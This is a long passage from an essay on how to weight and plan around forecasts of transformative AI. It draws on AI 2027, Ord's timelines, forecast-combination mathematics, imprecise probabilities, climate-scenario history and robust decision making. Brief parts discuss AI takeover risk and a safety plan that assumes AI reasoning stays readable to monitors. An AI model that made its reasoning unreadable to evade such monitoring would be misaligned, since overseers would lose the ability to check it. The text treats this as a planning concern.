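AI 2027 is a fairer test of forecasting than the earlier essay, because it became famous before anyone could check its predictions. Those predictions also scored lower than the essay's reputation would suggest. Public lists of predictions are fairer tests too, provided they include the failed predictions. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten predictions from the previous year and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

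*2025 in AI predictions* collects several bold forecasts that failed. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the September 2026 proof holds, McLau's forecast was nine months too early, while the typical researcher's was about 28 years too late. A list that marks predictions only as true or false counts McLau's as a failure even though it was much closer than the researchers' forecast, which can't be marked false until 2054.

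The number of resolved predictions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's two scenarios depend on companies continuing to scale up language models and getting better results. If progress had stalled in 2022, dozens of these predictions would have failed together, so they are closer to a few tests of one idea than to 50 separate tests.

Suppose a good scenario-writing method gets the broad path right 40% of the time and a poor one 20%. Two successes out of two would favour the good method by four to one, provided nobody chose those cases because they succeeded. This modest advantage mostly disappears if we count "What 2026 Looks Like" as only half a test, to allow for such selection, and AI 2027 as half a success so far. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

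Accuracy about the next few years may not carry over to later ones either, as Levermore warns about the 2016 survey. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 is probably harder to get right than his earlier essay because it contains more technological transitions, including models that keep learning while in use, entirely new architectures and the intelligence explosion. Most of those transitions have not happened yet.

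Some single-path forecasts predict slower change. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) disagreed sharply with the AI 2027 forecast and predicted that, by the end of 2027, nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The attack on Hugging Face already makes the first prediction hard to defend, and METR's evidence from Anthropic casts some doubt on the second. But "scary" and "meaningfully" have no agreed thresholds, so graders may still disagree about the result when 2027 is over.

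## How much probability should a favoured path receive?

Lasting disagreement among informed people is a good reason to assign most of the probability to paths other than one's favourite. Deciding how much to assign them is harder, and some philosophers doubt that there is an exact answer.

### The argument from disagreement

Ord argues for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI in the essay Forethought published on 18 March 2026. He says that people who disagree about the date are responding to evidence, since both sides have moved their dates earlier as AI improved. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people on the other side see things more clearly, even though this happens about half the time among equals. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

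His second reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. In 2023 Epoch AI compiled leading estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. An 80% interval excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution. Kokotajlo's interval for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165, although both helped to write AI 2027.

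Ord's median date for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after he wrote. In the Forethought essay, he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

These figures are about dates, so they limit a path's probability only if the path specifies when transformative AI arrives. Ord's distribution gives a 20% chance of arrival before early 2031, about 30% between then and 2038, and 50% for everything later. A path on which transformative AI arrives in 2030 therefore can't have a probability above 20%, however good the reasons for its other steps.

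Ord is much more willing to name a path once he assumes a date. If transformative AI arrived within two years, he would bet on something like AI 2027, with a company recklessly letting AI improve itself. But he gives arrival that soon a probability of at most 10%, so this version of the path can be at most 10% likely overall.

People who accept Ord's distribution could still expect very different sequences of events. His threshold for transformative AI covers several changes, and some of his readers expect them to come years apart. They can imagine AI and robots making half of all people unemployable while AI still can't match people at original thinking. Others reply that AI that could make so many people unemployable would already be doing research 100 times as fast as people do. If people would need ten years of research to reach superintelligence, such AI would need about five weeks,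 plus perhaps a month for training.

### Objections to averaging the experts

Experts' forecasts aren't independent if the experts have read the same papers and talked to the same people. In 2017, staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared their probability distributions for when AGI would arrive. The eight medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, but five of them fell between 2032 and 2035. Those five may have reached similar dates separately, or they may have influenced one another.

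Correlated errors can greatly reduce the value of averaging forecasts. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise this above two.

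The objection supports Ord's conclusion more than it undermines it. If the experts are partly repeating each other, together they know less than the same number of independent experts would, so the distribution should be wider. But a forecaster shouldn't weight a view by how many people hold it.

Deference makes the problem worse. If Alice moves her forecast towards Bob's and Bob moves his towards Alice's, a third person who averages the two will think they agree more than their evidence warrants. Some forecasters therefore publish something close to the view they would hold if they ignored everyone else's. One critic of Ord does this and gives the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Deferring to others would make this critic's median somewhat later, but would also raise the probability of very early dates.

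Some forecasters also have better records than others. Suppose someone had trusted the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament equally. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. After AI won gold, the experts should have had 79% of that person's trust. That is a large shift for a single result, and it shows only that the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters.

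Averaging estimates can also give too little weight to a correct argument. If one person in ten has found a good argument for giving a path 90%, and the other nine say 10%, the average is 18%. If the nine haven't heard the argument, their estimates are no evidence against it, but if they have considered it and still say 10%, they may have found a flaw in it.

The average of several forecasts can be too moderate even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving a path a 50% chance, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate 84%, because each piece favours the path by 7 to 3 and the two together favour it by 49 to 9.

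Critics also worry that a broad distribution can give people an excuse not to think, and Ord shares the concern. He expects some ministers who hear that nobody knows the date to assume whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't. A broad distribution is still a definite claim. Ord's implies a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so anyone who puts the chance at 50% disagrees with him and should be able to explain why.

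### Mixing several models

Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a forecaster to mix the 2023 distributions of three experts: Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Erdil's median date for AI automating all remote work is 2045, much later than Kokotajlo's. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

To mix three models, the forecaster gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and takes a weighted average:

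P(path) = w₁P₁(path) + w₂P₂(path) + w₃P₃(path)

Here w₁ is the forecaster's probability that the first model is right, and P₁(path) is how likely the path would be in that case. The following invented example uses three models that roughly match the three camps.

| Path | Fast-research model (weight 40%) | Slow-adoption model (35%) | New-methods model (25%) | Mixture | Mixture with a 15% reserve |
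| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated research leads to a fast takeoff | 70% | 15% | 5% | 34.5% | 29.3% |
| AI improves steadily and firms adopt it over decades | 20% | 65% | 25% | 37% | 31.5% |
| Progress stalls until someone invents new methods | 10% | 20% | 70% | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Something else | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Each model has a dominant mainline, at 65% or 70%, but the mixture has none. The mixture's most likely path differs from that of the most trusted model, because the new-methods model gives slow adoption 25% and a fast takeoff 5%. The forecaster would have to give the first model a weight of about 66% to put the fast takeoff above 50% before adding a reserve, if the other two models kept the same relative weights.

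Mixing two models' probability distributions is different from averaging their predicted dates. If one model predicts AGI in 2028 and another in 2046, the average is 2037, a year that may be unlikely under both models. A mixture would still have peaks around 2028 and 2046.

The last row of the table is the probability reserved for paths nobody has described. Without it, the forecaster would in effect be certain that one of the three listed paths will happen. To make room for the reserve, the forecaster multiplies the other probabilities by 0.85.

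The size of the reserve is hard to choose. The forecaster could check how often past sets of scenarios left out what happened. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of cases, so two misses in ten would give a reserve of 3/12, or 25%. But the answer depends on what counts as a miss. For instance, only a strict grader would count Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as a miss because of the break-in at Hugging Face. The reserve also has to be larger when the listed paths are more detailed.

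The reserve should also grow when something happens that was unlikely on every described path. Suppose an event had a 2% chance on each described path and a 10% chance if events were following some other path. If it happens, the reserve rises from 15% to 47%. The 10% is the weak point, because nobody can work out how likely an event is on a path that hasn't been described.

### Evidence for combining forecasts

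Combined forecasts usually do well when forecasters can test them many times. In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed more than 200 publications on combining forecasts and found that it generally improved accuracy, and that simple averages often did about as well as more complicated methods. In 2018 the M4 competition tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations.

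Part of the advantage of averaging forecasts is arithmetic. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 80%, another gives it 20%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. The averaged forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. An averaged forecast's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, though it can be much higher than that of the best one.

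These results only partly apply to transformative AI. Forecasters who make thousands of predictions can learn which methods deserve more weight, but transformative AI will arrive only once, and by then the weights will be of little use. Combining forecasts also can't remove an error that everyone shares. The superforecasters' and AI experts' probabilities for Olympiad gold average about 5%, which is still very low for something that happened.

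Mixtures do have one guarantee that holds even for unique events. If a forecaster gives a model a weight of 25%, the mixture gives every event at least a quarter of the probability that the model gives it. If that model turns out to be right, the forecaster will have understated an event's probability by at most a factor of four. Someone who had relied entirely on another model might have given the same event almost no chance.

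### Scoring a bold forecast and a cautious one

The logarithmic score measures such losses. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the path that happened. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −0.69 and 1% scores −4.6. A probability of 0% scores minus infinity, so nobody should give 0% to a path that could happen.

Suppose two forecasters agree on a list of ten paths and on which is the favourite. The first gives the favourite 70% and each of the other nine 3.3%, while the second gives the favourite 30% and each of the others 7.8%. The table shows their expected scores for different values of the favourite's true chance. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

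| True chance of the favourite | Expected score with 70% on it | Expected score with 30% on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −3.10 | −2.42 |
| 30% | −2.49 | −2.15 |
| 50% | −1.88 | −1.88 |
| 70% | −1.27 | −1.61 |

The bold forecaster gave the favourite a 70% chance, 7/3 times as much as the cautious forecaster did, and scores 0.85 higher if it happens. That lead goes to the cautious forecaster if any other path happens, because the cautious forecaster gave each of those 7/3 times as much probability. Since the possible gain and loss are equal, the bold forecaster has the better expected score only if the favourite's true chance is above 50%.

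The break-even point is exactly 50% because 70% and 30% are equally far from it. If the choice were between 60% and 30%, 60% would be better whenever the true chance was above about 45%. When the other nine paths are equally likely, a forecaster always gets the best expected score by giving the favourite its true chance.

The two forecasters also need to agree on the list in advance. A forecaster whose list consists of "AI progress continues" and "everything else" can get an excellent score without predicting much about the path.

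### Do we need exact probabilities?

A forecaster rarely knows the true chance of an outcome and may not be able to defend any particular estimate. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Anyone who finds that answer silly, as almost everyone would, already accepts that beliefs can be too precise for the evidence. The remaining question is how imprecise they should be.

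DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that we sometimes have no good reason to weigh conflicting considerations one way rather than another, so choosing a single number would be arbitrary. He proposes representing such beliefs with a set of probability distributions, and treating one outcome as at least as likely as another only if every distribution in the set agrees. If they disagree, the forecaster suspends judgement.

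This is different from believing that two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose someone can't tell whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. An open letter calling for a pause then grows from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures. If this person had thought the chances exactly equal, even such slight evidence should lead them to favour one answer. If they had instead put the probability that a pause would lower the risk at 40–70%, that range might move to 41–71%, and they would still have no settled view.

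Ranges suit detailed paths because small differences in the probability of each step have a large effect on the probability of the whole path. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of eight independent steps has a probability somewhere between 50% and 90%. The probability of the whole path is then between 0.4% and 43%. This range is wide, but even its upper end is too low to make the path a dominant mainline.

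DiGiovanni objects to taking the middle of the range because the middle depends on how the forecaster sets up the problem. For the eight steps, the forecaster could calculate the middle in two ways, and neither is clearly the right one. The midpoint between 0.4% and 43% is about 22%, but taking the midpoint for each step, 70%, and multiplying the eight together gives the path a probability of only about 6%.

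Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. The argument uses two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it's false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it's false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. A person with a precise probability will always want at least one of them, because the first is attractive below 60% and the second above 40%. Someone with a range of 30–70% may see no reason to accept either, and so miss the guaranteed $5.

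DiGiovanni replies that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid such mistakes without acting against their preferences. In Elga's example, they could plan to accept both bets.

A more practical version of the Bayesian argument is that choices reveal probabilities anyway. A government that prepares for a fast takeoff, or doesn't, is acting as if it had assigned one some probability. But a single choice doesn't reveal much about what that probability is. If preparations cost $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, they are worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so making them doesn't show whether the government believes 6% or 60%. A Bayesian could narrow the range by asking about other prices. If the government would pay $1 billion for the same preparations but not $2 billion, it is acting as if the probability were between 5% and 10%.

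DiGiovanni answers that the figure people give when forced to choose needn't reflect what they believe. They can use their beliefs about consequences to rule out some options, then decide among the rest on other grounds, such as moral duties. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help an organisation that cares mostly about consequences and has to divide a budget.

Very wide ranges cause a different problem. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a range from 0% to 100% can make it impossible to learn from experience. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it's false moves a range of 10–90% to about 53–99%, but leaves a range of 0–100% unchanged, because it still includes probabilities as close to 0% as you like. To be useful, a range therefore has to exclude some probabilities from the start.

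Critics of imprecise probabilities point out that the ends of a range are also somewhat arbitrary. DiGiovanni concedes this but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. He also accepts that superforecasters' precise estimates beat chance in geopolitics, but doubts that this shows how precise anyone should be about unprecedented events, such as the effects of a decision made today on a world with superintelligence.

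How precisely we should state the probability of a path to transformative AI depends on the question. A rough upper limit is enough to decide whether one path dominates. To compare forecasters or score them later, we need specific probabilities, even if the forecasters aren't confident in the last digit.

### What happened with climate scenarios

Climate researchers had much the same dispute 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse-gas emissions. The scenario writers gave no probabilities and insisted that none of the scenarios was central or most likely.

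Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people first need to know how likely such change is. As the IPCC (2007) later explained, proponents of assigning probabilities argue that if experts don't provide them, decision-makers will inevitably assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases in judgement.

Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped develop the scenarios, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". As the IPCC described this view, climate change involves deep uncertainty, so experts' probabilities may misrepresent how little anyone knows. Future emissions also depend on government decisions, which may depend on the forecasts.

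The IPCC had already taken a position close to Schneider's in its 2001 assessment, which called subjective estimates unavoidable for many events that people might consider dangerous. But it also acknowledged that some analysts preferred to wait for empirical evidence before giving numbers.

Schneider's side was soon proved right on one point, when climate modellers who needed probabilities for their own projections in July 2001 treated all 35 of the scenarios they used as equally likely. Equal weights are also a forecast, which depends on how many scenarios of each kind someone happened to write. A reader who gives each of CFG's five AI scenarios a 20% probability makes the same mistake.

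A later set of climate scenarios led to a more serious misunderstanding. RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways developed around 2011, is named after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers didn't present it as a forecast, but many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as though it was what would happen without new policies. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this label misleading. They pointed out that the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century.

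Both sides of the 2001 dispute could claim this as support. Schneider's side could argue that even a rough probability would have made the label hard to defend, while Grubler and Nakicenovic's side could argue that the trouble began when people singled out one scenario as the expected one. The first argument seems stronger, because readers singled one out even though the scenarios' developers hadn't. Still, publishing probabilities isn't always enough, since the AI 2027 team published some and many readers noticed only the year in the title.

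RCP8.5 was still useful for studying the effects of severe warming, just as an unlikely AI scenario can be useful for testing a safety plan. The mistake was to treat RCP8.5, which was chosen for another purpose, as the most likely future.

### When to change the weight on a path

A forecaster should raise the weight on a path when something happens that was more likely on that path than on its rivals. Suppose the fast path has a weight of 30%, and some milestone in automated research has a 60% chance of being reached by the end of 2027 if the fast path is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If AI reaches the milestone in time, the fast path rises to 72% and becomes a dominant mainline. If not, it falls to 16%. The milestone has a 25% chance overall, so the expected weight is still 30% (0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16%). A forecaster who expects the evidence to raise their confidence in a path on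 average should already be more confident in it.

An acceleration at a second AI company, like the one METR found at Anthropic, would raise the probability of the fast path more than higher benchmark scores would, if independent researchers could show that extra spending hadn't caused it. Two such findings would both count fully as evidence only if they came from largely separate data.

A forecaster can also give the favoured path more weight if there is evidence that several of its uncertain steps share a common cause. Ruling out a rival path raises the favoured path's probability too, but the forecaster should divide the rival's share among all the remaining paths, including the reserve.

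The probability given to a favoured path should fall if its milestones don't happen by their predicted dates, or if it turns out that two of its steps conflict or that its supporters all relied on the same source. It should also fall if the forecaster adds uncertain details to the path, or if somebody describes a new path that explains the evidence equally well and the probability reserved for unlisted paths was too small to cover it.

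## Does good planning need a most likely path?

Planners need to know what each plan would achieve on every path worth considering, and roughly how probable those paths are, but they don't need a most likely path. The plan that best suits the most likely path can even be the worst choice.

### What each plan would achieve

Suppose an organisation can afford only one of three plans, and AI may follow path A, B or C. The invented payoffs below show how much good each plan would do on each path. To find a plan's expected payoff, the organisation multiplies its payoff on each path by that path's probability and adds the results.

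| | Path A (45%) | Path B (30%) | Path C (25%) | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan, fitted to path A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Robust plan | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |
| C plan, fitted to path C | 0 | 2 | 25 | 6.85 |

The plan for path A, the most likely path, has the lowest expected payoff. The plan for path C has the highest, although it has a 75% chance of achieving little or nothing. Path C might be one where AI research speeds up within months, so only preparations made beforehand can help.

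The ranking depends on the payoffs. If the C plan's payoff on path C were 20 instead of 25, its expected payoff would fall to 5.6 and the robust plan would be best. If the A plan's payoff on path A were 15 instead of 10, its expected payoff would rise to 7.05, the highest of the three.

The ranking of the plans also depends on the probabilities. Moving five percentage points from path C to path A would put the robust plan first. If path B stayed at 30%, the A plan would come first only if path A's probability were above about 56%. So even a dominant mainline, at 51% for example, wouldn't justify choosing the plan that fits it best.

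A payoff of 25 may also be worth less than five times a payoff of 5. If value grew with the square root of the payoff, the robust plan would score 2.40, the A plan 1.72 and the C plan 1.67. An organisation that cares more about avoiding failure than about winning a very large payoff has good reason to prefer the robust plan.

If the organisation could divide its budget, the best division would depend on how payoffs grow with spending. If payoffs grew in proportion to spending, the organisation should still spend everything on the C plan, because any mixture would average that plan's 6.85 with something lower. But the first people to work on a problem can usually do the easiest and most valuable tasks, so later spending achieves less. Suppose payoffs grow with the square root of spending, so that half the budget buys 71% of the full payoff, and that the payoffs of different plans add up. An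 equal split between the A plan and the C plan would then have an expected payoff of 8.2. The best division would have an expected payoff of about 10.15, with 46% of the budget going to the C plan, 32% to the robust plan and 22% to the A plan, even though the A plan is the worst single choice.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Planners who can't agree on probabilities may prefer a rule that doesn't use them. They can compare plans by regret, which is the difference between what a plan achieves on a path and what the best available plan would have achieved there. On path C, for example, the robust plan scores 5 and the C plan scores 25, so the robust plan has a regret of 20. The planners then choose the plan whose largest regret on any path is smallest.

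Another approach is robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso propose in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) that people first decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

| What the planners compare | A plan | Robust plan | C plan | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected payoff | 4.8 | 5.75 | 6.85 | C plan |
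| Largest regret | 25 | 20 | 10 | C plan |
| Worst payoff | 0 | 5 | 0 | Robust plan |
| Number of paths with at least 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Robust plan |
| Number of paths with at least 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A plan or C plan |

The last two rows differ only in what counts as good enough. Raising the standard from 5 to 8 moves the robust plan from first place to last, so planners who use this rule must be able to defend the standard they set.

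Regret has a different weakness. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth plan that yields 30 on path A and nothing on the others. The largest regret rises from 10 to 30 for the C plan and rises to 24 for the robust plan. It is 25 for both the A plan and the new plan. The planners would now switch from the C plan to the robust plan, even though they reject the new plan and the original three plans yield the same as before on every path.

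### Robust decision making

In the early 1980s, researchers at the think tank RAND were investing heavily in computer simulations of combat. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the model-builders to predict the war while the ships were still at sea. The model-builders declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. RAND later developed robust decision making, which uses imperfect models to find the conditions under which a plan would fail.

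Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they could adopt and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how a plan performs each time.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make the plan fail.
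4. The participants weigh possible improvements against their costs, and repeat the cycle with a revised plan if necessary.

The process often starts with a plan based on somebody's best estimate of the future. A most likely path can therefore be a useful starting point, if planners then look for the conditions under which the plan fails.

RAND used this method with a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned, without considering climate change, to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate.

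Three of six uncertain factors explained most of the failures, but only when they occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could prepare for this combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

RAND then tested a version of the plan in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This change alone reduced the number of high-cost cases to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years. That plan reduced the number to 25. Other plans would have done better but been harder to carry out.

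RAND's study of federal terrorism insurance shows how a single expected future can mislead. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme that covered part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that without the programme, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND instead varied this assumption and 16 others across thousands of model runs. It found that the programme would save taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions, including almost any level of compensation above zero. Lempert and colleagues, who wrote both accounts, were describing their own organisation's method, so the accounts are not independent evidence that it leads to better decisions.

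Robust decision making would be harder to use for AI than for water planning. The water agency had a model that connected rainfall and investment to costs, but Sarma and colleagues note that no validated model connects AI capabilities to changes in society. A planner who ran a poor model 10,000 times could miss the same possibility in every run.

One of the method's predecessors, assumption-based planning, doesn't need a model. Planners go through a written plan and identify each assumption that would make it fail if wrong. For example, a safety plan may assume that people can read an AI system's reasoning, which stops being true in the AI 2027 scenario. The planners could ask developers to keep the reasoning readable, so that the assumption is less likely to fail. They could also fund monitoring methods that don't depend on readable reasoning, and decide in advance what evidence would show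 that the assumption was failing.

### Is "good enough on many paths" a sound rule?

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing. They see the appeal of robustness, since a plan that is best under one rough guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under other guesses that fit the evidence equally well.

They worry mainly that the rule may depend on probabilities after all. If planners prefer whichever plan succeeds in the most futures, they need some way to measure "most". The water agency counted each of its 200 cases equally, which looks very much like giving each a probability of 0.5%. The improvement from 120 failures to 25 would then mean cutting the chance of failure from 60% to 12.5%. Planners who adopted the rule because they distrusted probabilities would be using them without saying so.

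Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial answer to this objection. Some philosophers represent uncertain beliefs with a set of probability distributions. If these distributions aren't rival guesses at one correct answer, counting how many favour a plan isn't the same as calculating the chance that the plan is right. But planners who use robust decision making usually count futures, and exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that the objection is harder to avoid in that case.

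They also explain why planners should look for a plan that is good enough in many cases rather than one that is best in many cases. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. The combination wins. But if somebody divides it into a version with large subsidies and a version with small ones, each may get 30%, and taxes alone win with 40%. If voters can approve of every policy they consider good enough, supporters of the combination can approve of both versions, so dividing it needn't hurt its chances. This matters for planning because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

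The argument works only if "good enough" means a fixed standard. RAND's researchers usually define it by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available option. Mogensen and Thorstad reject that definition because regret changes with the list of options. They add that people would still call a runaway greenhouse effect a catastrophe if nobody could have prevented it, even though the regret would be zero because no policy would have done better.

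They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing. Voting methods that don't need a standard for what is good enough may work better than approval voting. Nobody has been able to observe the results of using robust satisficing for long-term policy, so for now the case for it depends mostly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable.

### Contingency plans and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts as a source of scenarios rather than as dates to optimise around. They advise planners to focus on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, especially where little preparation exists. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing that it will probably happen.

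The oil company Shell is the standard business example of scenario planning. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts how Shell's planners wrote several scenarios in the early 1970s, including one in which oil producers restricted supply and one in which growth continued. When the 1973 oil embargo began, Shell's leaders had already thought through such a disruption. But people remember this case because it worked, and *Polyscene* reports mixed evidence on whether scenario planning reduces bias. A workshop also typically produces only three to five stories, so it may leave out the future that happens.

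Governments can't prepare fully for every scenario at once, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess their plans. For example, they suggest revising assumptions based on a late arrival of transformative AI if AI can complete, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

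Both triggers would be hard to apply. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, or about two working days, so they can't show when AI can do tasks that take people several weeks. "More than half of AI research" could refer to tasks, working hours or results, and an AI system could do most of the tasks while people still supplied most of the important ideas.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against tying automatic responses to such triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. People dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. A trigger that leads only to a review is more flexible, but a government that doesn't want to act can hold the review and change nothing.

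The right time to act also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to depend on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before it goes on sale. Governments can wait for measurable job losses before paying for large retraining programmes. But they have to start preparing earlier, because setting up such programmes takes years of legislative and administrative work.

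Sarma and colleagues consider whether governments should plan for an early arrival, since being unprepared could do far more harm than preparing too soon. They object that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules could also favour large companies, or prevent useful research without anyone knowing what was lost. They recommend starting with measures that help on many paths, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. However, many of these measures wouldn't be ready in time if human-level AI arrived within a few years.

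In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic planned around how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe rather than when it would arrive. In the optimistic case, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, avoiding a catastrophe takes a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic saw its role as gathering evidence of this and raising the alarm. It planned a mix of research to cover all three. It also acknowledged that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. If so, no trigger based on earlier systems would give a warning.

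### Early and late arrival

Ord gives similar advice about dates in his Forethought essay. He thinks planning only for the presidential term in which transformative AI is most likely to arrive would be a mistake, because it would leave people unprepared for an early arrival and unable to take advantage of a late one. He recommends giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

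Ord believes that governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risks may do too much, although he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on. He thinks they probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book.

Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. If the chance of arrival within five years were 50%, the book would have to do more than twice as much good. Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which also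 favours quick projects. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for both early arrival and neglectedness.

Unfinished work may also have some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give an incomplete research programme to AI systems once those can do research. Without the programme, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument applies better to research than to a career in government, which nobody can hand over halfway through.

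One reader of Ord's Forethought essay replied that work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early. If so, people should give the early path more weight than its probability alone would justify. But Ord gives American controls on chip exports as an example of a policy that could do harm if AI arrives later. The controls may slow China down if transformative AI arrives soon, but if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

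### Paths that offer more influence

The C plan in the first table comes out best because the organisation can do so much more good on path C than on the others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It uses "leverage" to mean the expected effect of someone's work if a given path occurs, and compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought describes the piece as a rough research note and isn't confident in its conclusions.

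For people trying to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is how much they can reduce the risk multiplied by the value of a future without one. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because slower change would make it harder for a few people to seize extreme power. It also estimates that the future would be 55–90% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2045, mostly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore give the same leverage as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

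Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this, since they can start immediately. Funders probably can't, because new projects would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. Funders would also gain more from waiting. If the resources of the people working on these problems kept growing by 10–25% a year, those resources would be 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if full automation is more than ten years away.

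These estimates depend on contested judgements, including how much worse the future would be under Chinese influence. They also leave out how likely each date is. If the 2027 path were 10% likely and the 2035 path 30% likely, work aimed at 2027 would need three times the leverage to be as valuable as work aimed at 2035.

### Specialists in a mixed portfolio

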